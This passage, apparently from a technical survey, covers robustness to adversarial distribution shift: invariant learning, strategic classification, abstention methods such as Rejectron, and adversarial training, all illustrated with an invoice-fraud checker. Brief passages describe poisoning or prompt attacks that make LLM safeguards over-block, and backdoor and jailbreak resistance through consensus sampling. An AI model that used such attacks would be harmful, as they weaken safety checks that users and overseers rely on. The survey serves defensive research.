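Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds for two values of β, it holds for all of them. This requires either a = b or a + b = 1.25, which leaves four solutions. One ignores X₂ and has a = b = 0.8. Another always predicts zero. The other two use X₂ and are not invariant, but the penalty is zero for them too. With training environments at β = 20% and 25%, the solution with the lowest training loss is one of these two, with a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29.

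| Method | Loss at β = 20% | Loss at β = 25% | Loss at β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the penalty, as λ grows without limit | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical method therefore does worse than ordinary training when the correlation reverses. Adding any number of training environments with β below 28% would not change the predictor it chooses. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits coloured at these rates, the two methods did about equally badly.

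Whether an invariance found in some environments must hold in the rest depends on how the environments vary. If they depend smoothly enough on a parameter (technically, if the dependence is analytic), two environments are almost always enough for the exact invariance condition, at least when inputs and outcomes have finitely many values. This is because an analytic function's values on a small interval determine it everywhere. If the dependence is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Physical processes may often be smooth in this sense, but there is no reason to expect the same of shifts chosen by a fraudster.

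### Shifts in directions that nobody has seen

The training data may also leave the worst-case risk uncertain. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies a linear model in which hidden factors influence both the inputs and the outcome. If an input has shifted between training environments, the data determine its true effect on the outcome. If it has never shifted, many effects fit the data equally well. Each implies a different worst-case risk, and Kostin and colleagues take the highest.

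Suppose one input has never shifted, its true effect is somewhere between −K and K, and it may now shift by an amount whose average square is γ. A predictor that gives this input a weight of b then has an additional worst-case loss of

γ × (K + |b|)²

With K = 2 and γ = 9, a weight of 1 can add as much as 81 to the error, because the true effect could be −2. A weight of 0 can add at most 36. The best predictor ignores the input when shifts are large but uses it a little when they are small, because the input improves accuracy when nothing shifts.

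No choice of weight removes the remaining 36, which grows in proportion to γ. The designer can reduce it only by learning more about the true effect or by making the shift smaller. Both require acting outside the model, such as running an experiment or restricting what suppliers can submit. In experiments on gene activity, Kostin and colleagues found that existing robust methods fell further behind their own method as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

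### A pattern that holds until the checker uses it

Even with enough varied environments, all the training data predate the new checker. When an adversary chooses the shift, this limitation matters more than any of the technical failures above.

Invoice numbers are an example. A sham supplier whose only customer is the firm tends to send it consecutively numbered invoices. An honest supplier usually bills other customers in between, which leaves gaps. Suppose that in each of the firm's ten offices, 2% of invoices are fraudulent, and that 90% of fraudulent invoices and 5% of honest ones carry the number right after the supplier's previous invoice to the firm. The firm decides to send every consecutively numbered invoice to a clerk.

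| | Before fraudsters react | After they start leaving gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all invoices sent to a clerk | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Share of these that are fraudulent | 27% | 0% |
| Share of the remaining invoices that are fraudulent | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The pattern is equally strong in all ten offices, so it passes any test of invariance on the firm's data, and a hundred similar offices would give the same result. But fraudsters can skip a few numbers without losing anything. Once they all do, the rule catches no fraud. At 10,000 invoices a month and $5 a review, the firm then spends $2,450 a month checking 490 honest invoices.

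The new rule now affects the invoice numbers, but no office used it before, so the archive contains no information about its effect. Kostin and colleagues would call this a shift in an unseen direction. Adding data from more offices doesn't help unless some of them use the rule.

This does not contradict the theorem about direct causes. Invoice numbers do not cause fraud, and the theorem's set of environments includes those where somebody manipulates the numbers. The pattern is not invariant across that larger set, and it is a mistake to infer that it is from the recorded environments.

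The two tasks therefore differ in several ways:

| | Learning an invariant representation | Designing an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| What to optimize | Accuracy in the training environments, provided that the same rule is best in all of them | The worst-case risk W(θ), or another guarantee |
| Over which environments | Those that existed before the measure, in the hope that later ones share their invariances | The shift set U(θ), including environments that arise because of the measure |
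| What the designer may change | How the system turns its inputs into a prediction | Also which inputs it receives, what it may do and what an attack costs |

As the last row shows, the designer of an intervention has more options. For example, the firm could have warehouse staff record what arrives. No representation of the old inputs could supply this information, and a supplier cannot change it by editing an invoice.

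### Gaming and improvement

People sometimes respond to a rule in ways the rule-maker welcomes. A supplier who learns that the firm checks deliveries may start delivering. Strategic classification, the field that studies such responses, usually assumes that people know the rule and change their features whenever they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal models to separate improvement from gaming. They compare the average outcome after people respond with the average before:

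I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

If I(f) is positive, the rule f encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For example, an employer might favour programmers who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without becoming better.

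A rule that uses only a symptom can still encourage improvement if the cheapest way to change the symptom involves changing a cause. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a cause X affects the outcome Y, which affects a symptom Z, and the rule rewards only Z. Suppose that changing X by x and Z by z costs

x² − xz + ½z²

Someone who changes only Z can gain at most ½, by raising it by 1. Raising X by 1 and Z by 2 costs 1 and brings a reward of 2, for a net gain of 1. So people raise X as well, and the outcome improves by 1 on average. A designer therefore needs to know the cost of each change as well as the causal relationships.

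Finding rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure always found such a rule if one existed. To learn whether A causes B or B causes A, one could treat B as the outcome and make A the only feature that people can feasibly change. If the procedure finds a rule, A causes B, and if it reports that none exists, B causes A. Miller and colleagues prove that this works for every link in a causal graph, provided that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Archived data alone generally cannot determine these directions, so it is not enough for designing good incentives either.

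*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when a classifier that uses only causes is best after people respond to it. Suppose an applicant repays a loan if their income x plus family help u is at least 1. The bank can't see u, which is either 0 or 1. Applicants with x between 0 and 1 are ambiguous because their repayment depends on u.

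The bank lends only to applicants with x of at least 1. If a loan is worth enough that people will raise x by up to 1 to get it, every ambiguous applicant raises x to 1 and then repays, regardless of u. Everyone who still falls short started below 0 and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no errors. The same holds if people will raise x by more. If they will raise x by at most 0.5, the bank wrongly rejects someone with x = 0.3 whose family would have helped.

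Now suppose the bank also rewards education, which in this example does not affect repayment but is more common among people with family help. Some applicants will get a qualification instead of raising their income, and some of them will default.

The general theorem requires that ambiguity is limited to a region people are able to leave, and that raising the causes never makes the outcome worse. Góis and colleagues show a weaker result that holds without such a region. If a bank trains the best classifier on old data using only causes, the classifier's loss after people respond has an upper bound. There is no such bound if the classifier also uses other features. The evidence comes from simulations, some of which use real data for one feature. When simulated applicants made more effort than the bank had planned for, the causal classifier stayed accurate, while the one using all features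 began to make errors.

These results assume that the classifier takes the cause itself as input. A bank usually sees a payslip, which is an effect of income, and an applicant can forge a payslip without earning more. Similarly, a payment is justified because the goods arrived, but the checker has only a record of their arrival. The firm has to protect that record before it can rely on the theorem.

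### Policies that stay good elsewhere

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) extends invariance from predictions to policies, which choose actions and receive rewards. A set of inputs is invariant if, when the policy uses only those inputs, the distribution of the reward given them is the same in every environment.

They illustrate the problem with a hidden factor U that determines which of two actions is better. In a simplified version, U is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the first action earns U, and the second earns −U. An observed input equals U in the training environment and −U in the test environment. A policy that chooses the first action when the input is 1 and the second when it is −1 earns 1 every time in training and −1 every time in the test. A policy that ignores the input earns 0 on average in both.

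The same structure can occur in medicine. Saengkyongam and colleagues apply their framework to warfarin dosing. The action is the dose, the hidden factors are genetic, and the continents where patients received treatment serve as the environments. A patient feature that indicates a genetic difference on one continent may not do so on another.

Under several assumptions, the best invariant policy in the training environments provably also has the best worst-case performance of any policy. One assumption is that invariances in the observed environments also hold in the others. The invoice-number rule violates this. Another is that every environment has a counterpart where the observed inputs have the same distribution but the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden factors. As with direct causes, the adversary must be able to make the unstable inputs useless. If no relevant variables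 are hidden, invariance is unnecessary and the designer can pool the data.

Past decisions make invariance harder to test. If doctors used an unstable feature to choose doses, that feature affected patients' responses through the dose, so even an invariant set of features can look unstable. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the data to imitate a policy that uses only the features under test. The invoice firm's archive has the same problem, because the old checker decided which invoices to pay. But resampling corrects only for how the old policy chose actions, so it can't show how suppliers would have behaved under a different policy.

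### When a robust system needs a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove a result in the opposite direction, showing how to recover a causal model from robust decisions rather than use one to make them. They consider a system that can choose a suitable policy for each of a large set of causal manipulations. If all its policies are optimal, one can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for everything that affects the system's success. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret.

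The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a system predicts whether Y is 1 or 0 and scores a point when it is right, and that Y is 1 with an unknown probability p. Now force Y to be 0 in a fraction q of cases. The probability that Y is 1 becomes (1 − q) × p, so the best prediction switches from 1 to 0 when

(1 − q) × p = ½

If the system switches at q = 37.5%, p must be 80%. One can work out what causes what by manipulating other variables too and watching how the switching points move. The system's decisions therefore contain the causal model, whether or not its developers built one in.

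The theorem covers only systems that adapt their policy to each shift and come close to the best policy every time. A fixed payment limit does neither, but it still bounds losses. Its regret may be high because it also blocks some large, honest payments. The theorem therefore does not show that every measure against an adversary needs a causal model. A firm needs an approximate one if it wants low regret under many manipulations, but may not need one if it only wants to bound losses.

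The theorem also assumes that the system's decision does not influence the environment on which its success depends. Weather forecasting meets this assumption, but invoice checking does not if the checker's decisions change what suppliers send.

### When invariance is enough

For each input that a rule uses, the firm can ask how much an adversary would have to spend to change it without changing the outcome. Suppose a fraudulent invoice brings in $1,000:

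| Input | How a dishonest supplier could fake it | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between invoice numbers | Skip some numbers | Nothing |
| Several years of trading history | Buy a dormant company | $2,000 once |
| A warehouse record that the goods arrived | Bribe a member of staff | $1,500 per delivery |

The gaps fail this test, however stable they were in the past. Faking a trading history costs more than one invoice brings in, but the same history works for every later invoice, so the fraud is profitable from the third invoice onwards. Only the warehouse record remains too expensive to fake, provided invoices stay below $1,500. At the firm's limit of $10,000 per invoice, a bribe would be well worth paying, so the firm would have to require a second record for large deliveries or lower the limit.

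An input that passes can still be too weak to use alone. In the delivery example, the order was the only input that suppliers could not manipulate, and relying on it alone raised the error from 0.91 to 10. If an error of 10 exceeds the firm's limit, an invariant rule may have the lowest worst-case risk and still not be valid.

The test is much easier to pass if nobody gains from changing the inputs, which is the setting invariant learning was designed for. For example, when a firm opens an eleventh office whose honest suppliers number their invoices in their own way, it mainly needs to know whether its ten existing offices differ enough to reveal which patterns are local.

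## Abstaining on inputs the training data cannot settle

The invoice checker can abstain by passing an invoice to a clerk. Suppose each review costs $5, the clerk never makes a mistake, and the firm receives 10,000 invoices a month in the past mix. The worst-case error over any mix of known types is then the highest error rate among the types the checker still decides.

| Types a clerk reviews | Share of past invoices | Monthly cost | Worst-case error |
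|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | 40% |
| D | 0.1% | $50 | 2% |
| C and D | 5% | $2,500 | 0.5% |
| B, C and D | 30% | $15,000 | 0.1% |

The first $50 of review removes 38 percentage points of worst-case error because the type with the highest error rate is also the rarest. Removing the next 1.5 points costs $2,450, and removing the last 0.4 points costs $12,500. If the firm's error limit is 2%, reviewing only type D is enough to make the checker valid for every mix of known types.

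This calculation requires the firm to know its weak spots already. Otherwise, the firm needs a way to determine from data where the checker should abstain.

### Few errors and few needless abstentions

Goldwasser and colleagues define a goal for such a method and call it PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and it abstains on everything outside S. The true rule f belongs to a known class of possible rules. The learner succeeds if, with high probability,

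Pr_P[x is outside S] + Pr_Q[x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

and it must succeed for every P, every Q and every f in the class. The first term is the abstention rate on inputs like the training data, and the second is the rate of wrong decisions on test inputs.

It may seem odd to limit abstentions on P when the system will face Q. But if all the test inputs are of a new kind, a learner may have to abstain on every one of them, so no limit on Q could hold in general. The limit on P carries over to the extent that the two distributions overlap:

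abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

If the checker abstains on 1% of ordinary invoices and the distance is 5%, clerks receive at most 6% of the new ones.

The unlabelled test inputs are essential, because without them a learner could not notice an attacker who repeats a single error.

### Rejectron on an interval

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs that the training data leave open. Suppose the firm should pay for a certain part only if the unit price lies within some interval, but nobody has written down where the interval begins and ends. Past invoices at $40, $50 and $60 were payable, and those at $20 and $80 were not. A batch of 100 new invoices arrives:

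| Unit price | New invoices | Do the past invoices settle the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Below $20 or above $80 | 20 | Yes, refuse |
| $20 to $30 | 4 | No |
| $30 to $40 | 6 | No |
| $40 to $60 | 50 | Yes, pay |
| $60 to $70 | 12 | No |
| $70 to $80 | 8 | No |

With ε set to 5%, Rejectron proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier h that makes no errors on the past invoices. Suppose h pays between $30 and $70.
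2. It searches for a rival, meaning another interval that also fits every past invoice, and picks the one that disagrees with h on the most new invoices. This is the interval from $40 to $60, which disagrees on 6 + 12 = 18 of them.
3. Because 18% is more than ε, the algorithm abstains wherever the two disagree.
4. It searches again among the remaining invoices. An interval from just above $20 to just below $80 disagrees with h on 4 + 8 = 12 of them, so it abstains on those too.
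5. No rival now disagrees with h on any remaining invoice, so it stops. It has decided 70 invoices and left 30 to a clerk.

If the second rival had disagreed on only four invoices, the algorithm would have stopped there and used h for all four. It tolerates a few possible errors so that it does not abstain over every small disagreement.

This tolerance matters when the training data contain no payable invoices. Any rival interval must then fit in a single gap between two past prices. If 100 new invoices fall into 100 different gaps, each rival interval would make only one of them payable, so the algorithm refuses to pay all 100 and makes at most one error. If 40 of them fall into one gap, a single rival interval could make all 40 payable, so the algorithm abstains on them. It therefore catches an attacker who repeats one mistake, even when every copy lies close to the training data.

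Finding a rival takes no special software. The rival is a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible on an artificial data set, which contains many copies of each training example and one copy of each test input labeled with the opposite of h's answer. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test batch, so with ε at 5% there are at most 20 rounds.

The error guarantee has a short proof. The true rule f fits all the training data, so it is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test batch within S, f would disagree with h on that many inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

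### How much data it takes

Rejectron never abstains on a training example, because h and all the rivals agree there. It may still abstain on a new input from P, and the risk grows with the number of rivals. Let d be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of rules. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and for intervals on a line it is 2. With up to 1/ε rivals, the abstention rate on P is of order d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors but more abstentions. The two rates are equal when

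ε = d/(nε), so ε = √(d/n)

Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves an error of order d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.01%, compared with 1% for PQ learning. A PQ learner needs 100 times as much data to cut its rate tenfold, while an ordinary learner needs ten times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of rules, no PQ learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs, which matches the upper bound. With the constants included, the theorem for a fixed test batch guarantees only that errors and needless abstentions each stay below about 6% in this example.

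Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to the d/n rate by changing the goal. They set a price α for each abstention, where an error costs 1, and look for the abstentions that minimize the largest total cost under any rule that fits the training data. Every quantity in this problem is known, so a computer can solve it without knowing P, Q or f. If an attacker alters a fraction γ of the test inputs, the average cost is at most

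α × γ + a term of order d/n

This is essentially the loss the firm would have if it knew which invoices the attacker had altered and abstained on exactly those. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the second term is about 0.35%, including constants. The lower bound does not apply because Kalai and Kanade do not separately limit abstentions on P.

Their method also doesn't abstain every time the training data leave an answer open. In the example with 100 gaps, doing so would send all 100 invoices to a clerk, for a total loss of 100α, to prevent at most one error, which is worthwhile only if α is below 1%.

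### An attacker who sees everything

The version of PQ learning above assumes that test inputs come from a distribution Q that does not depend on the trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee against a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier and everything else about the system. After training fixes h, a test batch is drawn from P, and the attacker can replace any number of its inputs with anything. Rejectron chooses S only after the attacker has made these changes. Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can compute in advance which S it will choose for any batch.

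With high probability over the training data and the original batch, no attack can make wrong decisions exceed a fraction ε of the altered batch, or make abstentions on inputs the attacker left alone exceed ε. The intervention is therefore valid for a shift set that includes every possible batch of inputs, which no fallible classifier could achieve if it always had to answer. This guarantee is possible because the defender fixes the algorithm before the attack but applies it afterwards.

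In their experiment with repeated handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used 56,000 training images of eight lower-case letters. A random forest classifier misread 3.6% of ordinary letters, and a neural network classifier misread 1.3%. For each letter, the simulated attacker made 3,000 copies of one misread image, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. These copies made up half of a 48,000-image test set. A second test set used capital letters in place of the copies.

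The researchers compared a simplified relative of Rejectron with SelectiveNet, then a leading neural network that can abstain. SelectiveNet decides about each image separately. Its error rate was 0.81% with capitals in the test set but 77% under attack, even though it abstained on 24% of the attack test's images. The 77% presumably refers to the copies alone, since they were only half of the set. The simplified algorithm trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, then abstains on those that clearly look like test images. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate in both tests and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

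### What the guarantee requires

Rejectron needs test inputs in large batches. A second lower bound shows that a small batch limits the guarantee however much training data there is. With d = 10 and constants ignored, the best rate that can be guaranteed is about 3% for a month's 10,000 invoices and 17% for a day's 330 or so. Waiting for a batch also delays payment. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest deciding at once and running the check later, for example once a day to find offensive images that slipped through, but this is of little use to a firm that cannot recover its payments.

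An alternative is to decide on inputs one at a time. In a model from *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), an attacker inserts any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner answers or abstains each time and then sees the correct answer. All mistakes count, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, largely settle what is achievable over T inputs. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can limit itself to

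d × ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3) mistakes

and an average of at most two needless abstentions. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 480 mistakes. If it does not know the distribution, the best balance is of order √(dT) for both, or about 3,200 of each when constants are ignored. This second result assumes that the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Against an attacker who adapts, Blanchard and colleagues come close to the same rates only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

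The model suits tasks where the correct answer soon becomes known. A firm may never discover that goods it paid for did not arrive, so its checker would not get the corrections it needs.

All these methods also assume that the true rule stays the same. If the firm starts to accept a kind of expense that it used to refuse, its old examples are wrong, and abstaining does not reliably correct this. The rule must also be a function of the input. Two identical invoices can have different correct answers if the goods arrived in only one case, so the input has to include a trustworthy delivery record. When some of this uncertainty remains, the guarantee weakens quickly. If the best rule in the class misjudges a fraction η of cases in both training and testing, no learner can always keep both its error rate and its abstention rate on P below √(η/8). This bound is 2% when η is 0.333%, the checker's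 average error on past invoices.

### Attacks that force abstention

An attacker who cannot cause a wrong decision may still benefit from preventing any decision. Suppose the firm sends invoices of types C and D to a clerk who can review 1,000 a month, and honest suppliers submit 500 such invoices a month. If a hostile supplier submits 3,000 type D invoices in one month, the clerk needs three and a half months to review that month's invoices.

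If the checker decides the invoices that overflow the review queue, the worst-case error returns to 40%, and flooding the queue becomes a way to get fraudulent invoices paid. If those invoices wait for review, the 0.5% guarantee still holds, but honest suppliers have to wait too. Paying for more reviews would cost $15,000. The firm can limit the damage by giving each supplier its own quota of reviews or by charging $5 for every reviewed invoice that turns out to be false.

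Rejectron's guarantee does not prevent this attack. It limits how often the system abstains on honest inputs, but the honest inputs it does abstain on go to the same clerk as everything the attacker sends. Kalai and Kanade's bound includes the loss from the attack, at α per altered input, but only if each review adds the same loss regardless of how many reviews there are.

Some attackers can also alter other people's inputs. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a language model's safeguard block legitimate requests, either by adding adversarial prompts to them or by poisoning the data used to fine-tune the safeguard. Such an attack does not help anyone obtain harmful text, so a test that counts only harmful outputs would miss it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) accounts for such attacks with a loss that penalizes the system for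 misjudging an altered input and also for abstaining on it, with the penalty for abstaining depending on the size of the alteration. A designer can set a high penalty for abstaining after a tiny change, because the system should still be able to answer.

An attacker can also target the choice of reviewer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that alter inputs so that a system passes them to a less accurate expert, or to an associate of the attacker who earns money for each case. The cost table at the start of this section assumes a clerk who never makes a mistake, so it does not apply if a supplier can steer invoices to a clerk they have bribed.

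The option to abstain does not have to leave the defender worse off. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that in strategic classification, abstention never lowers the decision-maker's payoff if they choose optimally when to use it, because they could choose never to abstain. But choosing optimally requires predicting how people will respond, which a firm has not done if it sets its review rule from last year's invoices.

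### Faster algorithms

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set. For many simple classes of rules, this task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers have since looked for methods with guaranteed running times.

A learner can abstain on a whole test set. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) calls this TDS learning. If the learner accepts the test set, its classifier must have low error there, and it must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. A typical algorithm compares the averages of features, and of products of a few features, between the two sets and abstains if any differ noticeably. The method is efficient for several classes of classifiers when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

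Giving up on everything, however, is the most expensive way to abstain against an adversary. A supplier who shifts the averages slightly could force the firm to review all 10,000 invoices, at a cost of $50,000. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out that earlier TDS algorithms can give up after even a tiny shift. They present versions that tolerate a shift about as large as the permitted error, and the first efficient PQ learners for several common classes and training distributions.

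In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that judging a whole batch, as a TDS learner does, is no easier than judging each input, as a PQ learner does, at least when nothing is known about the training distribution. Any efficient TDS learner can be used to build an efficient PQ learner. When a TDS learner rejects a batch, it has detected some difference between training and test inputs. Applying it repeatedly to smaller regions isolates those that contain almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner abstains there. The equivalence also means that hardness results for one task carry over to the other. Without assumptions about the training data, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

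For halfspaces, the learner can avoid this problem if, before it sees the test set, it can get the correct answers to inputs it chooses. The invoice firm could do this by making up sample invoices and asking a clerk to judge them.

The other option is to assume something about the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) does this with a PQ learner that first trains a classifier and then removes suspicious test inputs in rounds. In each round, the algorithm groups inputs by whether the classifier labels them 1 or 0, and searches within each group for a polynomial in the features that is much larger on average over the test inputs than over the training inputs. It then finds a cut-off in the polynomial's value above which test inputs are at least R times as common as training inputs, and abstains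 on everything above it. Because each removed region contains relatively few training inputs, the abstention rate on P stays near 1/R or below.

Earlier filters compared the inputs without using the classifier's answers and needed a stricter kind of polynomial approximation. The new filter is much faster for several classes. In the table, m is the number of features, and the error and abstention rates are constants.

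| Kind of rule | Training inputs | Earlier running time | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a quadratic polynomial | Uniform over yes/no features | 2^O(m) | Polynomial in m |
| "Or" of s conditions, each an "and" of features | Uniform over yes/no features | About m^√s | m^O(log² s) |
| Combination of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | No earlier result | Polynomial in m |

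With 100 features, 2^m is about 10^30 steps, which no computer could carry out, while m³ is only a million. But real invoices do not have uniformly distributed, independent features, so the firm could not rely on these theorems directly. Noise is a problem here too. If the best rule misjudges 0.1% of cases in both training and testing, and the firm allows abstention on 5% of ordinary inputs, the error bound is about

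0.1% + (0.1% + 0.1%) / 5% = 4.1%

### Text and sequences of actions

A text generator has no single correct answer, so PQ learning does not apply to it directly. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models instead, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and looks up the probability that every model assigns to that output. It releases the output with probability

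(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

and abstains if R attempts fail. Suppose k is 3 and s is 2. If all three models give an output a probability of 1%, the algorithm always releases it. If the probabilities are 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%, it does so only 2.9% of the time.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With R = 10 and two of the three models unsafe 0.01% of the time, it is at most 0.1%, whatever the third model does. The choice of s also determines whether an attacker can force abstention. If s is 1, a single hostile model can make the algorithm always abstain by giving zero probability to every output the others produce. If s is 2 and the two safe models agree perfectly, the same attack makes it abstain only about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10).

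Even harmless language models often assign quite different probabilities to the same text, so the method frequently abstains. It also works better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, while one jailbreak often works on many of them.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a system that imitates an expert over a sequence of actions and has to decide when to stop. It is given the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment where actions have different consequences. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, selects a small group of other policies that fit the training demonstrations equally well, and the system stops as soon as one of them disagrees with it. The guarantee has the same two parts as in PQ learning: the system rarely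 stops in the training environment, and in the test environment it does almost as well as the expert up to the point where it stops. Running Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but the amount of data required in that analysis grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth by checking the whole sequence at once.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with 30 demonstrations in each. When the system stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how far this closed the performance gap between the plain imitator and the expert.

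| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Training episodes with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the group of policies carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four tasks, a random group of the same size did about as well. SeqRejectron also failed when a shift did not lead to unfamiliar situations. After a single shove at the start of an episode, the walker soon returned to states like those in its training, and SeqRejectron closed none of the gap.

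The experimenters chose these changes, and the algorithm could observe the expert in the changed environment beforehand. It could not do so if an adversary picked the change after deployment. A large enough change can also make the system stop in nearly every episode. The results also assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

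## Training against the worst case

Abstention leaves work for a person, so the firm would also like its checker to make fewer mistakes on the inputs an attacker would choose. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which gives type D almost no weight. Worst-case training looks for the system that solves

min over θ of max over Q in U of R(θ, Q)

An exact solution would have the lowest possible worst-case risk. In practice, an algorithm searches the shift set for the environment where the current model does worst, adjusts the model to do better there, and searches again.

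Suppose again that no type of invoice can become more than ten times as common as before. The firm trains the checker on the worst mix, finds the new worst mix, and continues. Two rounds might change the error rates like this:

| | A | B | C | D | Worst mix | Worst-case error | Error on past mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 40% | 1% D, 49% C, 50% B | 1.63% | 0.333% |
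| After round 1 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 20% | 1% D, 49% C, 50% B | 1.09% | 0.44% |
| After round 2 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 15% | 1% D, 99% B | 0.74% | 0.47% |

After the second round, type C is now easier than type B, so the worst mix no longer contains any type C. The worst-case error has more than halved, but the checker now makes about 14 more mistakes per 10,000 ordinary invoices, mainly because the training mixes contained no type A.

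With four types, a defender can find the worst mix by sorting them by error rate, but most shift sets are too large for an exact search. The highest loss found by an approximate search is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

### Training on altered inputs

The best-known version, adversarial training, uses a perturbation set, which limits how far an attacker can change each input. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) made it standard for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Suppose an attacker can change each colour value in an image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. For each training image, the algorithm does the following:

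1. It starts from a random image within the limit.
2. It calculates how the loss would change with each colour value, and moves every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. It repeats the last two steps, perhaps ten times, and trains the model on the resulting image with the original label.

Each repetition costs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten repetitions make training roughly 11 times as expensive.

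The search can also miss errors because it maximizes the wrong quantity. Training usually replaces the error rate with a smooth loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose a checker can pay an invoice, refuse it or refer it to a clerk. One alteration to the invoice gives the correct answer a probability of 34% and the other two 33% each. Another gives the correct answer 45% and a wrong one 55%. The first has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error. A search that maximizes the loss picks the first, so the checker appears to withstand the attack. Robey argues in his thesis that the attacker and the model should therefore have different objectives.

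Even a perfect search for the worst case around each training example may not be enough. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, shows that for some simple classes of rules, a learner that must pick one rule from the class can fail to be robust on new inputs. If the class has a finite VC dimension, a learner can succeed by going outside it, for instance by taking a majority vote of several rules.

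### Putting a price on the shift

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the Wasserstein distance. Instead of fixing the attacker's budget, they charge a price γ for each unit of change:

min over θ of E_P[ max over z of { ℓ(θ, z) − γ × c(z, x) } ]

Here c(z, x) is the penalty for changing a training example x into z. The search can treat each example separately because this penalty replaces a shared limit on changes to the data, which would otherwise link the examples.

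In the earlier delivery example, the most accurate rule gave the order a weight of 0.09 and the bill a weight of 0.91, for a mean squared error of 0.91. Suppose that the supplier knows what it delivered, and that changing the bill by d costs γd². If w is the weight on the bill and e is the rule's original error, the best attack increases the penalized loss from e² to

e² × γ / (γ − w²)

provided that γ is greater than w². With γ = 1, the average rises from 0.91 to about 5.2. Minimizing this quantity instead of the ordinary error reduces the weight on the bill to 0.73. The ordinary error is then 1.26, and the penalized loss is 2.7.

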